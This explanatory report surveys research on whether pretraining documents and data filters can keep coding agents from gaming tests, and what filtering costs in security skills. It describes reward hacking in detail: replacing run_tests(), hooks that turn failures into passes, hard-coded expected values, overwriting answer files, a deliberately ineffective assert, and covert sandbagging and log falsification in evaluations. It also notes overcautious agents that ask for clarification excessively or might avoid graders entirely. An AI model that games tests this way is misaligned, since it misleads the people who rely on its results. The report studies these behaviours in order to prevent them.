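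Documents can also backfire in a different way when they contradict what the model has already learned. After learning to cheat, models trained on Jose and Stastny's documents in favour of reward hacking scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that were not. Other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, did shape the later model as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create new associations but are unreliable at breaking old ones.

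A model should learn more easily from refusal documents, since they match the widespread view that cheating is wrong. But if the model has also learned in pretraining that people applaud clever shortcuts, the documents will have to counteract that association.

The last problem is that examples can teach a behavior too broadly. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it wrote examples of Gemini doing this. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" The team's explanation is that data of the form "if X, then Y" teaches "always Y" when X is present in every example. Similarly, if every failing test in a collection leads to a refusal, an agent could learn to report a problem whenever a test fails and never fix the code.

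Smaller habits also spread from training data to models. One Gemini model opened 52% of its answers with a direct verdict on the user's premise, and removing the training examples that did this lowered the share to 41%. To find such patterns before training, the team had a model read batches of the data and list recurring features. They kept the features that appeared in more than one batch and counted them across a larger sample.

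### A weak and a strong document

Suppose an agent is working on a billing program and three tests will not pass. Here is an invented document of the kind a language model might write if asked for a story about an honest AI:

> Aria is an AI known for its integrity. One day, three of Aria's tests would not pass. A less honest AI would have added a hook that changes each failure to a pass just before the summary appears. Aria would never do that, because cheating is wrong. Its manager was annoyed about the delay, but then she realised Aria had been right, and from then on she trusted it completely.

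The most specific sentence in this document describes how to cheat. It also implies that other AIs would cheat, and a model could act on that claim. The reason given for refusing, "because cheating is wrong", doesn't help an agent that has convinced itself a particular shortcut isn't cheating. Nobody learns why the tests failed. Google DeepMind banned two of the other faults from its own documents: the critic who ends up agreeing with the AI, and praise that isn't based on events.

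A stronger document might be a note that the agent leaves for its colleagues:

> As of Thursday evening, 211 of the 214 refund tests pass. The other three expect half a cent to round down, but the contract with the card processor requires rounding up, and the code follows the contract. I tried two fixes before I noticed the conflict. I could make the build pass by hard-coding the expected amounts for those three inputs, but Ottoline releases every build that passes, so she'd be sending out refunds without knowing that anyone doubted the amounts. I've left the tests alone, so the build still fails and tonight's release will have to wait unless she decides otherwise. If the contract is current, the three expected values need changing. If it isn't, the code needs a one-line fix, which I've put on a separate branch. I'd like someone in billing to confirm the rule before that branch is merged.

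This note mentions the cheat in one sentence, with only enough detail for the agent to recognise the temptation. The agent refuses because a particular person would believe something false, a reason that would also apply to cheats the note doesn't mention, such as skipping the three tests. The agent gives something up by refusing, and nobody congratulates it. It also does useful work by finding the contradiction and preparing for either answer.

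Google DeepMind planned each document by deciding what trait it should show, how the trait would appear in the agent's actions, and why those actions show it. In this note, the trait is honest reporting, the agent shows it by leaving the build failing and explaining why, and this counts as honest reporting because Ottoline relies on the result. The company also advises using the most capable model to criticise and rewrite drafts, which is consistent with Anthropic's advice set, where rewriting had a large effect.

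### Teaching the boundary with security work

A model that reads thousands of such notes may become wary of anything that involves breaking a test. But people legitimately ask agents to do exactly that. The documents should therefore include pairs in which the technique is the same and only the circumstances differ. In this invented pair, the agent finds the same flaw twice:

> The course staff asked the agent to attack their new grading program before term started, and gave it a copy with made-up students. A submitted program could overwrite the file of correct answers. The agent wrote one that did, ran it on the copy, and got full marks for an empty assignment. It sent the staff the program, the permission setting that would block it, and a test to confirm the fix. Then it started on the marks database, which the staff had also asked it to attack.

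> The agent's file reader had passed 17 of 20 checks when the agent noticed that its code could overwrite the file of correct answers. The team was going to use the score to decide whether to replace the old reader, and a 20 would have led them to switch to a new reader that still failed on nested quotes. The agent submitted its reader with the score of 17, described the three failures, and told the owner of the grading program that the answer file was writable. It did not try the overwrite to make sure, because nobody had asked it to test the grader and a trial could have spoiled the team's results.

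In the accepted task, the owner has asked for the attack, the agent stays within the agreed copy, and everyone knows what the full marks mean. In the declined task, the agent would be changing evidence about its own work without telling the people who rely on that evidence. If all the permitted attacks in the collection were on networks and all the refusals concerned graders, a model could learn to avoid graders altogether, and might then refuse to debug one.

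Pairs alone would still make failing tests look like moral dilemmas, which they seldom are. Most of the documents about tests should be uneventful:

| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The code has a fault | Fixes it, without remarks about honesty |
| A requirement has changed, and the developer asks for the test to match | Edits the test |
| The developer wants a quick demonstration with fixed data | Hard-codes the data and labels it |
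| A test contradicts the specification | Reports the conflict and leaves the test alone |
| The owner asks for an attack on a grader | Attacks it within the agreed limits |
| The agent could change its own score | Declines and reports the weakness |

Nobody has published the right proportions. A developer could find workable proportions by keeping some of the pairs out of training, turning them into real tasks, and giving the agent credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly. An agent that refuses everything would score zero, and so would one that attacks every grader it can reach.

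## Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

Filtering and refusal documents can at best make a cheat unlikely, and an agent makes so many attempts during reinforcement learning that it may still try one by chance. If the grader gives that attempt full marks, training makes the cheat more common.

### How a rare cheat becomes common

Suppose an agent attempts each of 8,000 training tasks eight times, for 64,000 attempts in all. Each task's grader has a flaw, which the agent exploits on any given attempt with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts are all honest is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one cheat is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

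| Starting rate of cheating | Expected cheats in 64,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 | 99.8% |
| A quarter lower | 4.8 | 99.2% |
| Ten times lower | 0.64 | 47% |
| A hundred times lower | 0.064 | 6% |

A small cut in the starting rate hardly helps. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained their XL model on documents about a Claude that never reward hacks, which lowered its reward hacking by about a quarter. A cut of that size would still leave at least one cheat almost certain here. A tenfold cut lowers the chance of a cheat much more, but a run with ten times as many attempts would bring it back to 99.8%.

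*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines a real loophole in which the designers of a coding task accidentally leave later versions of the software in the agent's copy. An agent that finds the official fix there gets the same reward as one that works out a fix itself.

How strongly training reinforces the cheat depends on the rewards of the agent's other attempts at the task. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, the agent attempts a task several times. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work through the case where every reward is 1 or 0. If k of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so each success gets a normalised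 reward of √((G − k)/k).

Suppose one of eight attempts cheats and the seven honest ones fail. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The cheat's normalised reward is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or √7, which is about 2.65 standard deviations above the average. Each failure gets −0.38. The cheat gets less when honest attempts also succeed:

| Honest attempts that succeed, out of seven | Normalised reward for the cheat |
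|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0 |

Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks the agent can't otherwise solve. If all eight attempts had failed without cheating, they would all have had a normalised reward of zero, and the agent would have learned nothing from the task. On a very hard task, the agent may only ever learn from attempts that cheat. Bay and Yearick estimate that, on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all right or all wrong, and so would teach the agent nothing.

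Bay and Yearick prove that the update's size is proportional to the standard deviation, which peaks when half the attempts succeed, so a lone success doesn't make the whole update unusually large. But with one success, the method pushes the model towards that single attempt, while an even split spreads the push over four successful attempts.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO when the most lopsided groups seem to dominate training. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the lone cheat gets an advantage of 0.875 and a success in an evenly split group gets 0.5. The cheat's advantage is still 1.75 times as large, down from 2.65 times with the division. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose attempts all got the same reward, so it keeps a group with a lone cheat and discards the groups in which every attempt failed.

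Each time training reinforces a cheat, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. If the cheating rate kept doubling, it would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 82% in 13 doublings. Starting at a rate ten times lower would add between three and four doublings. Better pretraining text could therefore delay the habit considerably without preventing it, mostly because the first cheat would take longer to appear.

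### What the calculation leaves out

Attempts at the same task are not independent, because an agent that notices a flaw once may notice it every time. In the extreme case, the agent would cheat in all eight attempts at a task or in none. That leaves 8,000 independent chances instead of 64,000 and lowers the chance of any cheating from 99.8% to 55%. If the agent did cheat in all eight attempts, they would all get the same reward, so it would learn nothing from them under GRPO.

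The rate also changes before the first cheat. Training on honest successes can make the agent better at the real task, which leaves fewer groups of attempts where a cheat scores well above the average, or it can make the agent more persistent and so more likely to explore the grader. Many cheats also fail. When Hu and colleagues' "always" model tried to replace a test function, only about a third of its attempts worked. Even a successful cheat can have little lasting effect, because training methods usually limit how far one update can move the model, and later updates may reverse the change.

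The calculation also assumes that pretraining text changes only p. A model that has read many reasons for leaving tests alone might also need more rewarded cheats before it forms a habit, or it might confine the habit to one flaw. Either effect would make the documents more useful than they appear in the table, but only an experiment could show whether it occurs.

### Cheats that were rare before training

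*Steering RL Training* describes a clear case of a rare cheat becoming dominant. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its answer, but not that it could replace that function with its own. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of attempts.

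By about step 80 to 100 of 200, cheats outnumbered correct answers in every run. After training, the model cheated on 79% of test problems, even though the researchers had varied the function's name. On another 14%, it answered correctly but still replaced the function. The same training without the loophole produced almost no cheating.

These figures roughly match the calculation. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, so a lone success had a normalised reward of √15, or about 3.9. If the reported batch size of 256 counts attempts, the model would have cheated or tried to cheat about 18 times by step 80 at its starting rate. The chance of at least one cheat or attempted cheat over the full run would still have been 99% with a starting rate ten times lower, and 37% with one a hundred times lower.

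The researchers also tried penalising cheats with a perfect detector, which held cheating near zero. Leaving those attempts out of training instead let cheating rise gradually to 0.9%, apparently because the model was still rewarded for correct answers that also replaced the function. Penalties based on a less accurate detector, which read the model's internal activations, kept cheating at zero. A later paper on the same model, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a medical chatbot partly rewarded for flattery during training, so the problem also occurs outside code.

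EleutherAI got the opposite result with larger models from the same family. It tried many forms of reinforcement learning on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, with different settings, mixtures of exploits, and feedback after failed attempts. In one typical run, the measure of cheating rose about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that rise was spurious, because honest programs with bugs passed incomplete tests and were counted as cheating.

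The difference may lie in how the loopholes were arranged. Qwen3-4B could use the same trick on every problem, so each success made the next more likely. EleutherAI's problems had 26 kinds of exploit. If 64,000 attempts were divided equally among them, a cheating rate of 1 in 10,000 would give any particular exploit only a 22% chance of being used even once. EleutherAI suspects instead that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a willingness to cheat from one problem to another, and both explanations could be true.

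In EleutherAI's fine-tuning test, GPT-OSS 20B was much more likely than Qwen 3 32B to use unfamiliar exploits unprompted. A test with documents led to a different conclusion about which model family seems more prone to cheating.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat on coding tests. The models learned about the cheats but mostly did not cheat more unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. All four models then went through reinforcement learning with graders that accepted the cheats. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, in two runs each, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

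The Olmo models had no post-training before they saw the documents, while the GPT-OSS models had already been post-trained, which might explain the difference. The team also had to encourage exploration by using larger groups and loosening the limit on how much an update could raise the probability of an unlikely choice. The comparison runs had the loopholes closed, so it isn't clear whether the Olmo models would have found the cheats without the documents. Still, testing a change to the training text before reinforcement learning could miss an effect that appears only once training rewards the behaviour.

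If a model cheats less at the start of reinforcement learning, this can sometimes reduce its final rate of cheating as well as delay the rise. When Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples that small models imitated, Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every share. But when 5% of the examples showed cheating, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and a Qwen coding model of the same size at about 40%. Both reached roughly 45–52% with larger shares. Those runs may have been too short to reach their final level, and worked examples of cheating influence a model much more directly than pretraining text does.

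*Echo Chamber* (2025) found that, in mathematics models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, reinforcement learning amplified one of the patterns in the pretraining mixture and suppressed the others. If the same happens with honest work and cheating, changing the pretraining text would have a lasting effect when it changes which of the two reinforcement learning amplifies.

### OpenAI's trial on a reasoning model

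The experiments above either made cheating more likely or did not change its starting rate. In March 2026 OpenAI published the closest trial so far to adding good documents and then testing whether agents game their tasks. The trial used the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which AIs face a dilemma and choose well or badly.

The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on roughly 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) about AIs that behave well, another on the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. The three finished models did about equally well on tests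 of science and programming.

| Tests after reasoning training | Good documents compared with bad ones | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice dilemmas like those in the documents | Good documents did better | Good documents helped and bad ones hurt |
| Seven chat tests | Little difference on five, and one win each on the others | Both kinds did as well or better |
| Agentic tests | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

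On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked as expected, although all three chose well far more often than the small models in the original study. The gap was narrower on questions from a textbook, which resembled the documents less.

The chat tests included deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and willingness to remove safety checks. Models trained on the good documents did better on a blackmail test, while those trained on the bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The second result is hard to explain if models simply copy the conduct described in their training documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, although the training did not target them.

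One group of agentic tests measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The other consisted of coding tasks with no honest solution. Some required an impossibly fast or short program, so any model that passed must have cheated. Another, adapted from an OpenAI interview question, required a classifier to reach an impossible accuracy, which encouraged the model to train it on the test data. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three models' scores did not differ significantly. The model with good documents scored best on the tests for falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on the test that involved checking a long document.

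OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment failures more salient, which may have helped the models learn good behaviour later. The documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests, in which case some of the improvement in chat would not carry over to ordinary use.

This result is evidence against the idea that general stories about well-behaved AI will stop an agent from rigging tests. It is weaker evidence against documents written specifically to prevent test-rigging, because few of the documents in this experiment showed an agent facing a failing test with a shortcut available. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too little. The experiment included no safety training, and ordinary post-training might have built on a good starting point in a way that training on mathematics and coding did not. OpenAI presented the work as preliminary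 and remained interested in other versions of the method.

### How little conflicting training it takes

Unlike OpenAI's trial, *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied what the later training rewarded. It used an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk could follow the Charter, a set of rules about qualifications and taking turns, or just pick the cheapest crew. This lets the researchers see which motive a model has learned, though the setting has nothing to do with cheating.

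The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter. After general instruction training, the model learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the Charter's choice was not the cheapest, it followed the Charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model trained on unrelated documents.

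Next, they changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk picked the cheapest crew in violation of the Charter. The rate of Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. Without the Charter documents it was 5%, so the documents still had a small effect. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised the rate only to 17% after the same conflicting examples.

The model that had stopped following the Charter still recited it, and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Similarly, an agent could mislead a developer by saying it disapproves of rigging tests while still rigging them.

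Coding practice has a similar ambiguity. A correct program usually passes its tests, so an agent can earn the reward by aiming for either a working program or a passing test. A task with a faulty grader separates these aims by rewarding programs that pass the tests but don't work. If a coding agent responded like the shipping clerk, a small share of such tasks could undo the effect of a very large collection of refusal documents.

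It might not respond so strongly, though. Ordinary pretraining text supports honest programming far more than it supports an invented set of shipping rules, and saving money is a familiar motive that needs little teaching. The conflicting examples also showed the model exactly what to do, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent has to find the cheat before training can reward it. Most conditions were run only once.

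Baines and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they repeated Li, Wichers and colleagues' experiment on agents threatened with replacement. When none of the later training examples broke the rules, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6% of the time with the documents and 44% without them. When 2% of the examples broke the rules, the rates were 31% and 65%. When 20% did, the rate with the documents was 67%, about the same as before any of this training. The documents reduced the effect of rule-breaking examples over a useful range but did not eliminate it.

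### Rules that later training never demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate a refusal for every possible cheat, so they need documents to cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested whether documents can do this. Their documents described all seven of the Charter's deciding rules, but the later examples, which all followed the Charter, demonstrated only five. Models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

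Much of the effect came from worked cases in the documents. When the researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on ambiguous examples, documents with worked cases raised Charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised it to 37%. This supports writing documents in which an agent faces a particular cheat and declines it, but also suggests that an agent will handle an unfamiliar cheat less reliably.

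An experiment with "Python 4", an invented programming language, gave similar results. Models used the rules demonstrated in the later examples, but they used the undemonstrated rules less as supervised training went on. In a separate reinforcement-learning run, use of the undemonstrated rules rose but levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

The documents also had less influence when the researchers replaced supervised examples with reinforcement learning. They trained Gemma-4-26B-A4B on cases where, again, the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. After supervised training, the documents increased Charter-following by 20 to 34 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. After reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew.

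When the model could reason first, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. In its reasoning, the model often used ideas from the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. Either way, knowing the rules was not enough to make the model follow them, even though the training never rewarded breaking them.

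### Why Anthropic's gains lasted

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning. They ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general supervised training. The other three had also trained on the constitution documents, and two of those had then trained on conversations chosen to teach good conduct. The versions that began with an advantage kept it, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

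The three projects used different documents, different later training and different tests.

| | Documents | Later training | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AIs facing general dilemmas | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training | Dilemmas, chat conduct, covert actions and impossible coding tasks |
| Baines and colleagues | An invented Charter | Examples or rewards that fit both motives, sometimes with 2% of examples against the Charter | Charter-following when it costs more |
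| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | Tasks that reward harmless behaviour | Blackmail and similar misconduct, knowledge of the constitution, and a broad automated assessment |

Differences in the later training probably explain most of the disagreement. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, as the documents did, so even the version trained without the documents became better behaved. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers, which put little pressure either way on what the model had learned about dilemmas. Baines and colleagues trained on examples that directly conflicted with the documents, and they saw the greatest loss of the effect.

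The documents also differed in quality. Anthropic had refined its collection over many versions and wrote it around one character, the same one that post-training later developed. OpenAI reused documents that were written for much smaller models and described many different AIs. This may be why the effect extended to blackmail tests in Anthropic's work, while in OpenAI's it mostly appeared on questions similar to the original ones. But no experiment has put both collections through the same later training, so it is hard to tell whether the documents or the later training explains the difference.

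Testing whether the effect survives reinforcement learning matters most for gaming. Kutasov and colleagues tested for other misconduct, which their reinforcement learning discouraged. OpenAI tested for gaming and found no consistent benefit. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that devise fixes for alignment failures, but said it had not tested whether the gains from these fixes persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

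Other work shows that an effect from midtraining can survive reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect of documents tying bad behaviour to a special mode survived, though this depended heavily on the training set-up. Jose and Stastny found that documents linking reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning changed how models answered ethical questions after the models had learned to hack. Neither result shows that documents can stop the hacking itself while a grader keeps rewarding it.

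To test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, researchers would need to train matched models with and without documents about refusing to cheat, then train both further with reinforcement learning in which, for example, 0%, 0.2% or 2% of the tasks have a faulty grader. They would need to repeat each run several times, because when a model first cheats depends partly on chance, and record when cheating begins and how common it is at the end. A later start would be useful even if the final rate were the same, because it would give the developer more time to notice the cheat and fix the grader.

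## What security, testing and debugging skills would lose

Even if a filter made agents game their tasks less, a developer would have to weigh that gain against the loss of any skills the removed text taught. Software testers spend much of their time looking for ways a wrong program could still pass, and an agent that rigs a test has found one of those ways.

The Python line `assert (total == 5, "wrong total")` is meant to stop a program when a total is wrong. It never does, because the brackets turn the check and the message into a pair of values, which Python always treats as true. An agent that knows this can explain why a test has passed for months despite a wrong total. It could also write the line on purpose, and a hurried reviewer might miss it.

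### Skills that draw on the same text

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs until one makes it crash. Mutation testing means planting a small fault in working code, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and checking whether any test fails. If none fails, the tests have a gap where a cheat could also go unnoticed.

| Skill | Celebration | Neutral technique | Defensive write-ups | Filter that would do the most harm |
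|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing code for flaws | Some, mainly contest write-ups | A lot | A lot | One that removes exploit techniques |
| Writing adversarial tests | Some | A lot | A lot | One that reacts to words like "break" and "bypass" |
| Fuzzing | Little | A lot, mainly tool manuals | Some, mainly crash reports | One that blocks the names of security tools |
| Mutation testing | Little | A lot | Some | One that removes accounts of weak tests |
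| Tracing why a test passes wrongly | Some | A lot | A lot | One that removes whole pages for a boastful sentence |
| Spotting gaming in another agent's work | Possibly a lot | Some | A lot | One that removes both praise and criticism of cheats |

Nobody has traced these skills back to particular documents, so the ratings are judgements. The last row is the least certain because people who boast about cheating often explain how they hid it and what they told the teacher afterwards. A reviewer could use these details, which a reference page leaves out.

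The training data that developers choose for security models gives some support to the other rows. *RedSage* (2026) describes a model trained on 28,637 selected documents and a much larger amount of general security text. The selected documents include reference works on known kinds of attack and manuals for command-line and hacking tools. The rest teach skills through hacking tutorials, example attack code and write-ups of penetration tests, in which someone breaks into a system with the owner's permission. These write-ups resemble the capture-the-flag accounts that a cheating filter would mark as suspicious. A filter that labelled pages by source could easily remove all of them.

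### What filtering did to knowledge of biology

*Deep Ignorance* is a detailed public test of what a model loses when a developer removes a field of knowledge from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To find this text, they searched for suspicious terms compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. In the main pretraining stage, they removed every page the search flagged, 8.4% of the total, from the filtered models' data. In midtraining, the stronger filter also removed every flagged document, 9.36% of the total. The weaker filter kept flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless, and removed 4.96%.

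The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little. They replaced the removed text with pages that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the models still trained on plenty of science. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

A model could score 46% on the usual multiple-choice test of the lost knowledge just by picking the longest answer. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. It also made a second test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered model on the first test and scored about at chance on the second.

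The team saw no overall loss in common sense, reading comprehension or the 53 general knowledge test subjects that had little to do with the removed text. Scores in school and college biology did not fall much either.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. They report that the models' scores improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge.

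Putting the information in the prompt had a much larger effect. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when given the abstracts. An agent with a search tool could fill many gaps in its knowledge the same way, including gaps about how to cheat. In CAISI's logs, GPT-5 downloaded a contestant's write-up and took the answer from it.

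O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not against propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. A developer wants nearly the opposite from a cheating filter, which is meant to change an agent's disposition and leave its skills intact. If the distinction holds for gaming tasks, a filter that removed technical accounts of cheating along with admiring ones could do lasting damage to an agent's debugging knowledge while barely changing its disposition to cheat.

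But this distinction may not fully hold. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, removing text about AI changed how models chose between good and bad actions, at least before post-training.

### Why exploits are harder to separate from programming

Biology suited this method partly because of its distinctive vocabulary. Writing about exploits shares most of its words with ordinary programming.

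In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) compiled a list of terms to distinguish hands-on offensive writing from conceptual or defensive discussion. The list includes "shellcode" and the names of hacking tools, but also `printf` and `malloc`, which many C programs use to print text and reserve memory. It includes "call" and "test" because they are processor instructions. The researchers applied the list to a collection of security documents, where such words are a useful sign that a text is practical. The same list would flag a lot of harmless code if it were applied to a whole pretraining corpus.

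Good labels were also available for biology. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP benchmark came with about 20,000 papers labelled as relevant to biological threats and about 60,000 general biology papers. A classifier could learn from these to tell the two kinds apart. Nobody seems to have published a comparable collection that pairs admiring accounts of exploits with neutral accounts of the same exploits.

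A more basic difficulty is that much of the skill used in exploits is programming skill applied to an unusual goal. A programmer who understands how a program stores data in memory is already close to understanding what happens when the data doesn't fit. Biology is different in this respect, because a student can learn a lot about cells without learning how to make a virus spread more easily.

In Anthropic's tests on about a thousand open-source projects, its Mythos Preview model took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6's most serious result was a single crash of middling severity. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this, and attributes the ability to general improvements in areas such as code and reasoning. It gives a similar explanation for Sonnet 5's security skills.

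A filter could not remove exploit skill entirely without making the model a worse programmer. But a model that programs well could probably work out many of the removed techniques itself, so the lasting loss might be smaller than the number of pages removed suggests.

Lee and colleagues taught models to refuse hazardous questions and answer harmless ones. For security, they added defensive and other harmless material from the same field, because the model was likely to refuse too much without it. They had not needed to do this for biology, where harmless knowledge is less close to the hazardous kind.

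Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. O'Brien wants to test whether a filter can remove offensive knowledge while leaving other software skills intact. He calls this "plausibly difficult", but adds that he had also expected it to be difficult in biology.

### The cost is unmeasured

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have removed security or exploit text from pretraining and then measured coding, testing or debugging skills. Anthropic's filter for weapons text caused no significant drop in code scores, but the text it targeted had little to do with code. Lee and colleagues included tests on computer security and college computer science, but both were multiple-choice, and their method kept the hazardous text in training.

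The best available clue comes from medicine. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained small models on educational web text after removing the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct answers to exam-style questions. The table shows the increase in loss compared with a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text, so higher numbers mean worse performance.

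| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

General subjects barely changed, but the increase for biology was between a quarter and just over a third of that for medicine. Filtering individual tokens removed more medical and biology knowledge, in roughly the same proportion. This is less encouraging than Rathi and Radford's result, in which the largest token-filtered model did not do noticeably worse on multiple-choice biology questions. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, since a model can become less sure of an answer and still choose it.

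If filtering out exploit text hurts debugging the way filtering out medical text hurts biology, a standard coding benchmark could miss the damage. In most such benchmarks, a model writes or repairs a program, which is then checked with tests that somebody else wrote. A developer would need to measure the related skills directly, for example by planting faults in a program and counting how many the agent's own tests detect. The loss would probably be much smaller than in biology, though, because a filter for text that admires cheating would remove far less than a fifth of the corpus.

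There is also indirect evidence from Anthropic's recent models. Quartz (2026) reports that the company withheld security-focused training from Claude Opus 5, and that the model's security skills improved anyway. It found flaws in 79.4% of one set of tests, almost level with Mythos 5 at 80%, but turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Epoch AI explains that these are separate abilities because an attacker who has found a weakness still has to find the exact inputs that make the program do what the attacker wants.

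According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 was also the best model on some coding tests at its release, so a model can be excellent at programming without security-focused training. The pattern was similar for an earlier model, Opus 4.7. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing that model's security abilities during training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged those abilities similar to Opus 4.6's, although Opus 4.7 was more capable overall.

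The models compared differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of one change in training. Withholding extra security practice is also a much milder change than removing what people have written about security. Still, the comparisons suggest that finding flaws depends mostly on general programming ability, while building exploits needs something more specialised. A filter that removed text about techniques would probably hurt exploit-building first.

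### The PHP flaws of October 2026

It might seem that a defender could manage without the ability to build exploits. A recent case suggests otherwise. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains how they worked:

- If PHP ran out of memory while it was still setting up a request, its clean-up code could treat half-finished data as valid.
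- Data belonging to one request could remain in use after PHP had released the memory that held it, and a later request could then pick it up.

Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* reports that the security firm Calif discovered the flaws in an August audit using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another security company, Wiz, found them independently. Calif's staff contributed their own expertise, and one of its researchers cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

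The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, says that people had identified some of the problems underlying these weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. In 2026, researchers built working attacks, which persuaded people to fix the software. A model that could point out suspicious code but not write exploits, the skill that sounds most offensive, might only have added another report to those that people had already dismissed.

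Attackers could use the same knowledge immediately. Details leaked two days before the fixes, according to TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes*. The Vanguard USA reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. The PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack, but Amazon's security team said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

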